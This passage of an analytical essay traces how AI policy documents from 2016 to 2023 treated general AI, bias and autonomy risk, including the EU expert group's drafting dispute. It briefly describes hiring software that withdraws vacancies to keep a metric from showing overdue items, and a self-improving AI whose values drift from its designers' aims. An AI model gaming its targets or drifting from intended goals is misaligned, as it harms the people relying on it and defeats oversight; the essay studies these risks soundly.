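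The forecast was also more confident than the council's own evidence justified. John Holdren and Megan Smith, President Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer, wrote in the covering letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or before about 2036. Yet a later chapter cites one of the surveys Bostrom had used, in which half the respondents saw at least even odds of general AI by 2040. Those respondents could have agreed with the letter only if they thought nearly all of that chance fell between 2036 and 2040. According to a footnote, expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

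The council had some reason to discount the survey. It cited a review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012, most of which predicted general AI within 20 years, and those whose dates had passed had been wrong. It also cited a study that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips. But that finding should lower confidence in "at least decades" too. The council also knew that experts could underestimate progress. The best error rate on a popular image recognition test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%, and the council wrote that the pace of improvement had surprised specialists.

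Perhaps because of this, the council asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting closer. Some told it to watch for single systems that could handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others suggested watching for one method that does jobs that used to need several. The most common technical answer was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish, for example, might learn much faster to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

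The council recommended that a federal subcommittee keep a list of such milestones, update it as expert opinion changed, and report regularly to senior officials. It also wanted companies to tell the government when a milestone was likely to be reached soon. These recommendations suggest that the council took the subject seriously and did not think the technology was impossible. They also gave later officials a way to notice that the forecast was failing.

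### "Far more mundane"

*AI in the UK*, published in April 2018 by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, drew on 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses. It adopted the UK government's definition of AI as technologies that perform tasks which would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating. The report used "AI" to mean narrow AI unless otherwise stated. The committee reasoned that recent progress had been in narrow systems, which would probably affect people most, while there had been "little to no progress" on general AI.

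The committee based that last statement on written evidence from one person, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. His opinion was not eccentric in 2018, but "no progress" is hard to judge when nobody knows which advances will matter. A researcher who thought larger networks would lead to general AI would have said the field was making progress all the time.

In its summary, the committee called many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". It had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but decided that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The risks included prejudice in training data, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, control of data by a few companies, and uncertainty about who is liable when a system causes harm. The committee applied the word "mundane" to AI's opportunities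 as well as its risks, though people often remember it as a judgement on risk.

The committee reached its position without calling machine learning "just statistics". It considered writing about "machine learning", which many computer scientists preferred as more precise and less likely to mislead the public. It kept "artificial intelligence", partly because the public knew the term and partly because machine learning might not always dominate the field. It added, contrary to the view that the statistical mechanism should determine policy, that in many cases the exact mechanism by which a machine simulates human intelligence has no bearing on the social issues.

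The committee came closest to Marcus's position in its advice on research. Some witnesses told it that deep learning needed too much data, that the growth in cheap computing power was slowing, and that no AI system had anything like common sense. Bostrom, who gave evidence in person, was one of its sources for the last point. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics, a campaigning organisation, thought the technology might plateau once researchers had solved the easier problems. Other witnesses were more hopeful, pointing to specialised AI chips and to DeepMind, which had successfully applied its Go-playing system to chess. The committee concluded that the focus on deep learning risked "distracting attention away from other aspects of AI research", and that government and universities should support other approaches.

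This advice about spending holds up whether or not deep learning was about to stall, because companies were already investing heavily in it and public money might achieve more elsewhere. The committee also recalled that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had considered neural networks a "sterile" area, and that many researchers agreed with him for decades. That history is a good reason to fund unfashionable ideas, and equally a reason to doubt experts who say that a method has reached its limits.

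The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote that "[b]lanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators should handle AI in their own sectors. Witnesses had argued that product liability and data protection law already covered many of the issues, that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and that badly designed regulation could hold back innovation and make British industry less competitive. One witness warned that if the law covered only "AI", companies would stop calling their products AI. The witnesses who wanted immediate action mostly couldn't say what a new law should contain.

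Hardly any of these points depend on what machine learning is. The Law Society did argue for waiting because AI was "still relatively in its infancy", which is an argument about the state of the technology. But a lawyer could accept the other points while believing that general AI was ten years away, or that language models understood every word. The view that AI is "just statistics" is therefore only one of many possible explanations for why Britain had no AI law in 2018.

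The committee did address autonomy. One of the five principles it proposed for a voluntary code was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018) treated this as the report's main recommendation. The principle limits what people may hand over to AI, so it would forbid an army from letting software choose targets. It would not help much with a system that finds a harmful way to do an ordinary job, like the software in the earlier example that withdrew vacancies so that none would be overdue.

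Some peers also saw the technology as stranger than the word "mundane" suggests. In a November 2018 debate, recorded as *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, the former defence secretary John Reid welcomed the committee's work but described the new machines as having a nature "entirely different from those we have been used to" (Reid, 2018). He spoke of people "ceding control" as they reaped the benefits.

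### The full argument, from a think tank

Zysman and Nitzberg came much closer to the complete deflationary argument in their 2020 paper for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. John Zysman is a political scientist at Berkeley, and Mark Nitzberg ran a research centre there. They argued in roughly the following steps:

1. Machine-learning systems are "engines of statistical inference", which reproduce correlations between inputs and outputs in their data.
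2. They therefore work poorly on cases unlike those they have already seen.
3. They also have no general model of the world, so they can't reason about causes, understand emotion or exercise judgement.
4. General AI needs those abilities, so it would take significant breakthroughs to reach it.
5. Governments should therefore work on the problems of narrow AI, such as bias and autonomous weapons, and should do much of this sector by sector.

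Zysman and Nitzberg illustrate the second and third steps with examples. A system that finds tumours in scans can be more accurate than a specialist, but it can't have a hunch that an odd shape reflects something unusual about the patient. A self-driving car can detect an object in its path without seeing that a bale of hay is about to fall off the truck ahead, or that a child may run after a ball. They also describe pupils fooling around before a lesson when an adult walks in. Whether the pupils should stop depends on whether the adult is a teacher or the caretaker, and they need a sense of what is going on to know that this matters.

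The paper shows one way the critics' arguments reached people who write about policy. It opens with a quotation from Marcus, who compares deep learning to a power screwdriver, useful for some jobs in a world that also needs hammers and pliers. It cites him again for the claims that question-answering systems cleverly match text instead of reading for understanding, and that AI systems have no idea what their tasks are for. This is good evidence that Marcus influenced the paper, but not that he or the paper changed what any government did.

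Zysman and Nitzberg's argument is weakest where it infers the limits of statistical inference from the failures of current systems. The failures were real, but they mostly attribute them to the method, when the cause might have been how much data and computing power the systems had. GPT-3 was available as a test case. They mention that it could write pages of coherent text from a two-line prompt, then class it as narrow AI, along with voice assistants and self-driving cars, because each of these achievements "is still a tool". But a tool can be general-purpose, and GPT-3 could already attempt many different tasks.

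They also moved quickly between general AI and conscious machines. They wrote that it was "fanciful to legislate about something that does not yet exist", which sounds like a dismissal of general AI, but the "something" was a conscious machine. Legislators can reasonably decline to write laws for conscious machines, but that leaves open what to do about a capable system with no inner life.

Zysman and Nitzberg were aware of autonomy risk. Nitzberg was executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which Stuart Russell had founded in 2016 to work on keeping AI systems beneficial and under human control. The two wrote that they were setting aside "dramatic risks", including general AI that might endanger a whole society "or worse", and added that such concerns were part of Nitzberg's professional responsibilities. So he thought the problem deserved a research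 centre but not yet legislation. That division of labour makes sense if the research is finished before legislators need it. However, an official who read only the abstract would have seen the advice to focus on narrow AI "instead" of general AI without learning that one of the people giving it worked on the risks of general AI.

### Leaving general AI out of scope

Other governments covered general AI in a sentence or two. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) divided AI researchers "in highly abstract terms" into two camps. "Strong" AI meant systems with intellectual capabilities equal to or greater than people's, and "weak" AI meant solving specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science. The government adopted the "weak" approach. It did not say when strong AI might arrive or argue that it was impossible.

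The German definition also covers more than statistics. It lists five kinds of work: software that proves statements by logic, systems that store expert knowledge, pattern recognition, robotics, and interaction between people and machines. Machine learning is named only under pattern recognition. The only trace of the cognitive claim is the quotation marks around "understanding" in a line about analysing language. The most likely reason for choosing weak AI is practical. The strategy was mainly about how to spend around €3 billion by 2025 on research, companies and professorships, and German manufacturers could only buy the kind of AI that existed.

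In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, put a similar limit on its advice to agencies. The *DRAFT Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, from January 2020, "focuses on 'narrow' (also known as 'weak') AI" and excludes "strong" or "general" AI as more theoretical. The final version that November did the same. The guidance's description of general AI mixes sentience with a wide range of abilities and the power to self-improve, a confusion that the term "strong AI" also invites.

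Germany defined weak AI as solving specific problems and strong AI as at least equaling people. The American guidance drew much the same distinction between "narrow" and "general" AI. Neither government had an obvious place for a system that could do hundreds of different tasks, some of them badly, so officials could easily treat anything short of general AI as narrow. This practical problem had little to do with when general AI would arrive.

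In 2021, the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) called AI a "system technology", comparable to the steam engine or electricity, which changes a whole society over decades. It gave the government five tasks, the first of which was "demystification", or replacing inflated images of AI with realistic ones. The WRR therefore thought that AI was enormously important and that people had exaggerated ideas about it. These views are compatible, since a technology can change society without understanding anything, as electricity did.

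### Documents that took general AI seriously

The European Parliament had taken a bolder line in February 2017, when it noted a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity" in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. In a 2016 draft, the rapporteur had given a timescale of a few decades and warned that people might lose control of their creation and even fail to ensure the survival of the species. Parliament dropped that warning from the final text, but still told designers, in an annex, to build in kill switches. It also asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should eventually have legal status as "electronic persons". That idea attracted most of the ridicule, and it may have made the rest of the resolution easier to ignore.

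In July 2017, an expert conference convened by Japan's communications ministry published draft guidelines on AI research for international discussion. One of the nine principles, controllability, advised developers to test systems in closed environments such as laboratories before releasing them. It also suggested that people, or other trustworthy AI systems, supervise the systems and be ready to shut them down or disconnect them from networks. The experts were describing autonomy risk in almost exactly the sense used here, without first deciding whether AI understands anything or when general AI would arrive.

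The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued the Beijing AI Principles in 2019 with leading universities and Chinese technology companies. The principles called for continuous research on the potential risks of general AI and superintelligence. Two years later, the UK government's National AI Strategy took "the firm stance" that it was critical to "take seriously the possibility of AGI" (quoted in Holland Michel, 2023, *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*). It also said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI, meaning general AI whose goals conflict with people's. A UK parliamentary committee had found the real risks mundane only three years earlier, but the two documents had different writers, so the contrast is weak evidence that anybody changed their mind.

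None of these documents forced a developer to do anything. The European resolution was a request for legislation, the Japanese principles were a draft for discussion, the Beijing ones were voluntary, and the British strategy was mostly about growth and skills. But they show that a government in this period could discuss autonomy risk in respectable language, so officials who left the subject out could have included it.

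The two groups sometimes agreed about the facts. Finland's 2019 programme, also quoted by Holland Michel, said that AI "may reach the performance level of humans" or exceed it at most tasks in 20 to 50 years. The White House's "at least decades" is nearly the same forecast. The Finns looked forward to that date, while the Americans saw it as a reason to focus on other things.

Holland Michel also lists a 2019 US research plan among the policies that assume continued progress towards general AI. A year later, the same government's guidance for regulators left general AI out. These positions are compatible, because a research agency can fund work on something that doesn't exist but a regulator can't inspect it. Still, a country's position on general AI could depend on which office wrote the document.

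### How common was the framing?

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) gives broader evidence of what policy documents were like than a handful of clear cases can. Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed two groups of AI researchers in 2019, one of 98 people and one of 86, mostly through specialist mailing lists. They also collected 40 English-language documents on AI policy and ethics from 2017 to 2019, written by governments, campaign groups and companies. They sorted definitions of AI into those that compared machines with people ("doing things that require intelligence when humans do them") and those that compared machines with an ideal ("taking actions to achieve specific goals").

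Fifteen of the 40 policy documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions the documents did give, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Researchers more often described ideal or goal-directed systems, which accounted for 72% of the definitions they wrote in the first survey. However, only 18 people wrote one, and the two people who sorted the answers initially agreed on just 56% of them. The second survey avoided that disagreement by asking researchers to choose between ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred an ideal one. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' own.

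Krafft and colleagues worried that officials who pictured human-like machines would pay too much attention to hypothetical future systems and too little to those already in use, such as licence plate readers. The deflationary hypothesis predicts the opposite. If Krafft and colleagues were right, the view that AI is "just statistics" can't have influenced policy much by 2019.

But a definition is poor evidence of what its writer thinks about general AI. Krafft and colleagues' example of a human-like definition, from the Alan Turing Institute, is almost the same as the one the Lords committee used just before limiting itself to narrow AI. Another definition they count as human-like, from a UK House of Commons committee, is also deflationary, since it calls AI "a set of statistical tools and algorithms" that simulate elements of human behaviour. So the study shows that officials seldom defined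 AI as statistics and nothing more, but not that they expected machines to become like people, because Krafft and colleagues didn't code the documents for that.

Officials might also have put present harms ahead of autonomy risk because they followed researchers' priorities. In the same surveys, 83% of researchers agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI research and development, and 82% said the same of economic inequality, compared with only 42% for an existential threat to humanity. An official who copied those priorities would have ended up with much the same agenda, without any view on whether machine learning was just statistics.

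Holland Michel's findings give even less support to the idea that deflationary views shaped early AI policy. His paper for Chatham House, a London policy institute, draws on national AI strategies, bills, technical literature and an expert roundtable held in March 2022. He argues that policy assumes AI has unlimited potential to do whatever human intelligence can do. He mainly criticises exaggerated hopes. Poland, for example, proposed adding a requirement for AI to the specifications of other publicly funded investments, and several countries set out to spread AI through the economy before asking where it worked. Holland Michel holds a deflationary view himself, writing that AI "is not actually intelligent", and he criticises governments for not sharing it.

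He gives examples but no count, so his evidence can't establish how common the assumption was. He also treats the standard definition, which refers to tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence, as a sign of belief in boundless technology, but "tasks" doesn't mean "all tasks", as the Lords' use of the phrase shows. His examples of economic enthusiasm are more convincing, and they fit the other documents. The White House report expected AI to be a major driver of growth, and the German strategy called it a key enabling technology.

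Governments could thus consistently be very optimistic about what AI would do for the economy while expecting little trouble from AI acting on its own, because narrow systems can create a lot of wealth. Officials' deflationary views were mostly about general AI rather than AI as a whole, and were mostly based on forecasts. Neither Krafft and colleagues nor Holland Michel counted how many documents set general AI aside, so the table below shows the range of positions but not how common each was.

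| Document | Year | Description of AI | Treatment of general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council | 2016 | Machine learning as "a statistical process"; narrow AI as a set of separate problems | Not expected "for at least decades"; little effect on current policy, but milestones to monitor |
| European Parliament, robotics resolution | 2017 | Autonomous robots that sense, adapt and may learn | Could surpass people in the long term; kill switches for designers |
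| Japan, draft research guidelines | 2017 | Software that can change its own outputs or programs by learning | Controllability as a principle for AI systems, whatever their generality |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | 2018 | Technologies that do tasks otherwise requiring human intelligence | "Little to no progress"; outside the report unless stated |
| German Federal Government | 2018 | Methods for solving specific problems, including logic, robotics and pattern recognition | Defined as "strong" AI, then left out without a forecast |
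| Beijing AI Principles | 2019 | No definition | Continuous research on its risks |
| *DRAFT Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* | 2020 | "Narrow" or "weak" AI that learns to perform particular tasks | Theoretical and out of scope |
| Zysman and Nitzberg | 2020 | "Engines of statistical inference" | Needs significant breakthroughs; set aside for governance, though a subject for research |
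| UK National AI Strategy | 2021 | Machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially by learning from data | A possibility to "take seriously", including the risk of non-aligned systems |
| WRR, Netherlands | 2021 | A "system technology" like electricity | Not the focus; "demystification" of AI comes first |

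## Why did long-term risks drop out of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines?

The drafting of the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI is unusually well documented, because the drafters published an earlier version and several people involved later described the arguments. During drafting, the guidelines lost a list of "red lines" that AI should never cross and most of a passage on general AI. Industry seems to have pushed out the red lines, but the dispute over general AI was largely between experts who disagreed about whether it was realistic.

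The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. It asked the group for voluntary ethics guidelines and, separately, for recommendations on policy and investment. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them, in slides for a European Parliament panel (Metzinger 2019). Klöver and Fanta also included lobbying associations in their count of industry members, which gave industry 26 seats, or half the group (*No red lines*, published in English by the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch).

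Industry held half the seats, but that did not let it dictate the text. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, explained in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that members had to adopt documents by consensus and would vote only if that failed. In her view, this meant that no set of stakeholders could impose its opinions on the others. That is a fair point, but a consensus rule also makes it easier to remove a controversial passage than to keep one. Any member who objects strongly enough to a sentence can hold up the whole document, and this group had only nine months.

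### The December draft

The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December. The chapter on ethical principles ended with five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, governments scoring their citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". A notice at the top warned that members had not agreed on how worrying these were. The longer-term part had its own notice, which called it "highly controversial".

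The group began that part by saying that all current AI was "still domain-specific" and needed trained engineers to specify its targets precisely, which any deflationist would accept. But it then argued that some future developments might be very harmful, even if very unlikely, so it made sense to spend money on finding out more about them. Its examples were conscious machines, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision.

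A footnote explained the worry about self-improving AI. A general AI might design a more powerful successor, which would design another, and so on. Even if engineers had carefully given the first system human values, nothing would guarantee that they survived each redesign. This version of autonomy risk doesn't require the system to be conscious.

The argument from low probability and high harm has a familiar weakness: it seems to work for any catastrophe somebody can imagine. We would normally deal with this by multiplying the harm by its probability, but the group conceded that nobody can compute the probability of events this rare. So the argument needs some minimum standard of plausibility, and the members disagreed about whether general AI met it. The standard could be fairly low, since the group proposed research rather than restrictions.

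Putting general AI next to conscious machines probably made the passage harder to defend. Another footnote warned that artificial consciousness could create large amounts of suffering in machines, and that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build it. Readers who found that far-fetched had a reason to dislike the whole passage, including the part about systems drifting from their designers' aims.

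### What was left in April

More than 500 people commented on the draft, and the group presented its final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April. A short paragraph on long-term risks survived, so Klöver and Fanta overstated the change when they reported that the section had "disappeared completely". The paragraph repeated that AI was domain-specific, accepted that one could hypothesise about long-term concerns, and called for regular assessments of them. The group also moved all the critical concerns from the first chapter to the end of the document, after a list of the good things AI could do.

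The paragraph no longer gave examples or explained how a self-improving system might lose its values. A single footnote replaced this material. It lists general AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "Transformative AI", all of which some members thought "can be examples of such long-term concerns (currently non-existing)", but adds that "many others believe these to be unrealistic". The AlgorithmWatch article quotes the footnote in slightly different words, probably because the sentence had been translated into German and back.

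The footnote records roughly how opinion divided but not why. An official who read only the final version would have learned that many experts considered general AI unrealistic, but would not have found the argument they were rejecting.

### Red lines and industry

The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando, to work out which uses of AI Europe should never allow, and they held several workshops. According to Klöver and Fanta, their list covered research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Hegemann (2019), in *Eine Frage der Ethik*, an article for the German newspaper Die Zeit, adds artificial consciousness and systems that make ethical decisions by themselves and act without human control. The red lines overlapped with the longer-term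 concerns, although most dealt with technology that already existed.

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives had pressed to remove the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also a member, said the head of DigitalEurope had made sure that "red lines" was removed. DigitalEurope is a lobbying association whose members included Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Its head declined to comment. Pachl and Metzinger had both lost the argument, so they weren't neutral witnesses, but they came from different backgrounds and their accounts agree.

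Some of the softening happened before the public saw a draft. The December section already referred to "critical concerns" instead of red lines. But elsewhere in the same chapter, the group had written that "[c]itizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which amounts to a red line. The final April guidelines omitted that sentence and allowed scoring if there was a clear justification and the measures were proportionate and fair.

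Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", by which he meant organising ethical debates to delay or replace regulation. In an April 2019 opinion piece, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks, though he also thought they were the best in the world on the subject. In his slides, he proposed spending 12.5% of the planned investment on a European ethics centre and a teaching network across universities, to move the debate away from industry.

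Smuha disputed that everything had become negotiable. The final text says that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, an AI system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledges the point about trade-offs in his slides. But this rule doesn't name any use of AI, so a company that wanted to sell facial recognition to the police would have to decide for itself whether the rule applied. The guidelines were also voluntary, so the company could ignore them.

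The deflationary view is a poor explanation for why the red lines disappeared. A company can oppose a ban on one of its products whatever it believes about machine understanding. If anything, people who wanted policy to focus on present uses of AI had reason to fight for the red lines on facial recognition and citizen scoring.

### General AI and the experts

The debate over general AI is a better test of the view's influence. Smuha wrote that no other point provoked as much discussion as general AI and artificial moral agents, and that members argued about them until the last hour of the last meeting. The public comments were just as divided. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents counted as risks at all. Smuha reported that the two sides often did not match the stakeholder groups.

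As the group's coordinator, Smuha had some reason to play down the role of industry. Klöver and Fanta, who had no such reason and wrote mostly about corporate influence, also attributed this change mainly to academics. They reported that Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, had threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Klöver and Fanta do not say who described the threat or what reasons the two gave. Their article draws on interviews with Metzinger and other members, so the account may well have come from people who disagreed with Dignum and Floridi.

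A threat from Floridi and Dignum would have been awkward for the group, because it had taken the five principles in its draft from AI4People, a project whose main paper the two had written with eleven colleagues. But they did not get their way on everything. The final guidelines dropped beneficence, one of the five principles and another of the most disputed points.

Floridi had explained his scepticism in a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon. He thought truly intelligent machines were logically possible but "utterly implausible", because people have little idea how human intelligence works and no idea how to start building another kind. He accepted that computers were replacing people at more and more tasks, such as landing aircraft and finding the fastest route. But he argued that computers could do these tasks without understanding anything, because people had filled the world with sensors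 and data that suit computers. He considered fears of superintelligence a distraction from the real problems of digital technology.

This combines the cognitive, predictive and political claims, and Floridi's premise about understanding is about grasping meaning as well as performing tasks. But his explanation of why machines succeed weakens the reassurance. If a system can replace a pilot without understanding flight, it isn't clear which other tasks require understanding, or why a system without it couldn't do serious damage. Floridi could answer that such systems will stay confined to environments that people have prepared for them. That was a reasonable generalisation from experience in 2016, but it was a forecast that could turn out wrong.

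The deflationary view could plausibly have influenced the final text. Floridi, a prominent member of the group, had argued in print that superintelligence was not worth worrying about, and he reportedly threatened to leave over the passage. The group then cut it down and noted that many members found the idea unrealistic. However, the account of his threat rests on one news report, and his published opinion doesn't show what he said in the meetings or what persuaded the others. Some may have worried that a passage resembling science fiction would discredit the rest of the document, and some wanted a more positive tone. Klöver and Fanta mention that Floridi had recently been willing to join an ethics board at Google, but he had published his scepticism years before, so a connection with Google isn't needed to explain it.

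Participants' beliefs about what machines are also did not reliably predict which side they took on long-term risks. Metzinger, who fought for the long-term section, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. This is close to the social critics' argument that talk of intelligent machines lets their owners avoid responsibility. Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, would have known that machine learning was statistics, yet he worked with Metzinger on late additions that the group did not use and shared his disappointment with the result.

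Keeping the December wording would probably have made little immediate difference, because the passage asked for research and the guidelines were not binding. Its removal could have mattered more by influencing the officials who used the group's work when they prepared the EU AI Act, but the drafting history can't show how they read the footnote.

### Oversight without general AI

The guidelines still covered some autonomy risks after the dispute. One of the draft's ten requirements was "Governance of AI Autonomy", under which more autonomous systems would need more extensive testing and stricter governance. The High-Level Expert Group also wanted systems to keep behaving as intended when they received less feedback on their performance. This requirement would have suited the hiring software that withdrew vacancies to stop them becoming overdue, although that software is far from general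 AI. The final version had seven requirements, including human oversight as well as technical robustness and safety, which covered fallback plans for when something goes wrong.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group, focused on this more practical side in its response to the consultation. In their submission, Avin and Belfield did not mention general AI or the longer-term concerns. They asked the EU's expert group to keep robustness and safety as stand-alone requirements, comparing an AI system to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it was resilient and safe for its users.

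Most of their other suggestions came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report they had helped to write. They recommended mathematical proofs that a system will work as intended, "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and protection for whistleblowers. They also thought it might sometimes be appropriate to monitor the hardware, data and skilled people that go into AI, much as governments monitor nuclear material. They described both the "robot apocalypse" and the utopian story about automation as tropes with obvious shortcomings.

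Avin and Belfield may have avoided general AI for tactical reasons, or they may have thought that security measures were more useful in guidelines for companies. Either way, an organisation that studies existential risk did not use its submission to defend the passage that Metzinger was trying to save. The organisation got part of what it asked for, since the group merged robustness and safety into one requirement but kept it separate from the others.

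## Did the view put bias ahead of autonomy?

The EU's expert group was one of dozens of bodies that wrote ethical principles for AI between 2016 and 2020. Researchers have counted the topics these documents cover, and in each count fairness comes up somewhat more often than safety and far more often than general AI. So there is a real difference that the deflationary view might explain, but it is smaller than it looks, and bias wasn't at the top of the wider policy agenda.

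### What the ethics guidelines covered

The largest count, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), covered 84 documents, including 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies, and sorted their wording into eleven ethical principles. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard did much the same with 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 well-known guidelines and usually counted a subject only if at least one paragraph discussed it.

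| Count | Documents | Fairness | Transparency | Safety | Human oversight | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin, Ienca and Vayena | 84 | 81% | 87% | 71% (all avoidance of harm) | No separate category | No category |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 100% | 94% | 81% | 69% | No theme |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 82% | 73% | 73% | 55% | None, according to Hagendorff |

Fairness leads safety by only 9 to 19 percentage points, and the counts are not independent, because many documents appear in more than one sample. The categories are also very broad. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted words such as "diversity", "accessibility" and "remedy" under justice and fairness, so a company's one-line promise to make its products accessible would count as much as a long report on discrimination. These counts show which words a respectable set of principles had to contain, but they don't measure how much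 anyone cared about them.

The zeros for general AI are less reliable. Two of the three teams counted ethical principles, and general AI is a kind of technology, so it was very unlikely to become one of their categories. The 84 documents include Japan's draft research guidelines, which made controllability a principle.

Hagendorff was wrong to write that none of the 22 guidelines he reviewed discussed general AI. Five of them at least mention it. The OpenAI Charter, a 441-word document, is almost entirely about general AI, and the Asilomar AI Principles call for strict controls on systems that can improve themselves. The 2016 White House report, the Beijing AI Principles and the EU guidelines also mention the subject. Fairness still appears in far more of the guidelines, 18 of the 22.

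Hagendorff also changed his mind about the guidelines' supposed silence on general AI. In the preprint, Hagendorff (2019) called it the "most striking" omission. In the published version, he listed it among the omissions "that can be justified", because the technology was "purely speculative". He also wrote that real experts generally found the idea of strong AI rather absurd, though in the same passage he said that significant parts of the AI community considered general AI likely. His paper is therefore evidence about the deflationary view as well as the guidelines, because at least one scholar evaluating AI ethics in 2020 thought general AI was remote enough to justify leaving it out.

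### From principles to rules

Two American policies show what these priorities looked like in practice. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and divides each rate by the highest one. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

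The law sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, the employer in the earlier example, whose model invited 60% of group A and 30% of group B, could publish its ratio of 0.5 and keep using the model, although it might lose a discrimination case. The software that withdrew vacancies so they wouldn't become overdue would need no audit, because it doesn't assess candidates. Enforcement started in July 2023. For a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and employers have a lot of room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

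The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in October 2022, was broader but not binding. It set out five principles for automated systems that could significantly affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. The systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should know when one is in use and how it contributed to a decision, and should be able to turn to a human where appropriate.

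Both documents describe AI as a deflationist would. The New York law covers processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", and the Blueprint has a similar list. The lists may be broad simply to prevent evasion, so they don't prove that the deflationary view influenced either document. A law covering only "AI" would invite employers to say their software was just a regression, as a witness had warned the Lords committee.

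### Innovation came before both

Bias was not the US government's main concern in early AI policy. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, read 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020 and labelled every paragraph that raised a policy problem. The most common problem was how to realise AI's benefits. Fairness or bias came up in 41 documents, compared with 49 for the workforce and education and 54 for security or military matters. Fairness, inequality, civil rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up only about 16% of all the problems mentioned.

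Schiff also found that innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 of the 63 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. When officials discussed ethics, they often presented it as a way to get people to trust AI and therefore use it. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch. Schiff labelled the paragraphs alone, so another reader might get somewhat different numbers, but the pattern is clear enough. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, found that documents from a wider range of governments and organisations combined the old aim of economic growth with a newer hope that AI would help solve social problems, and didn't discuss whether those aims were compatible.

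This matters for the causal question because a government that mainly wants more AI has a reason to neglect any risk that might slow its growth. Such a government would probably neglect autonomy risk whatever it thought about machine understanding. But it also has a reason to deal with bias if bias might lead voters or customers to reject AI.

### Where autonomy was already on the agenda

Officials did worry about machines acting on their own, but only when the machines were weapons or vehicles. In its 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council said superintelligence should have little effect on current policy and made 23 recommendations. In two of them, it asked for evidence that systems used to make decisions about people were fair and effective. In three others, it asked for a single government policy on autonomous weapons, rules that would let self-driving vehicles and drones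 operate safely, and a proper discipline of AI safety engineering.

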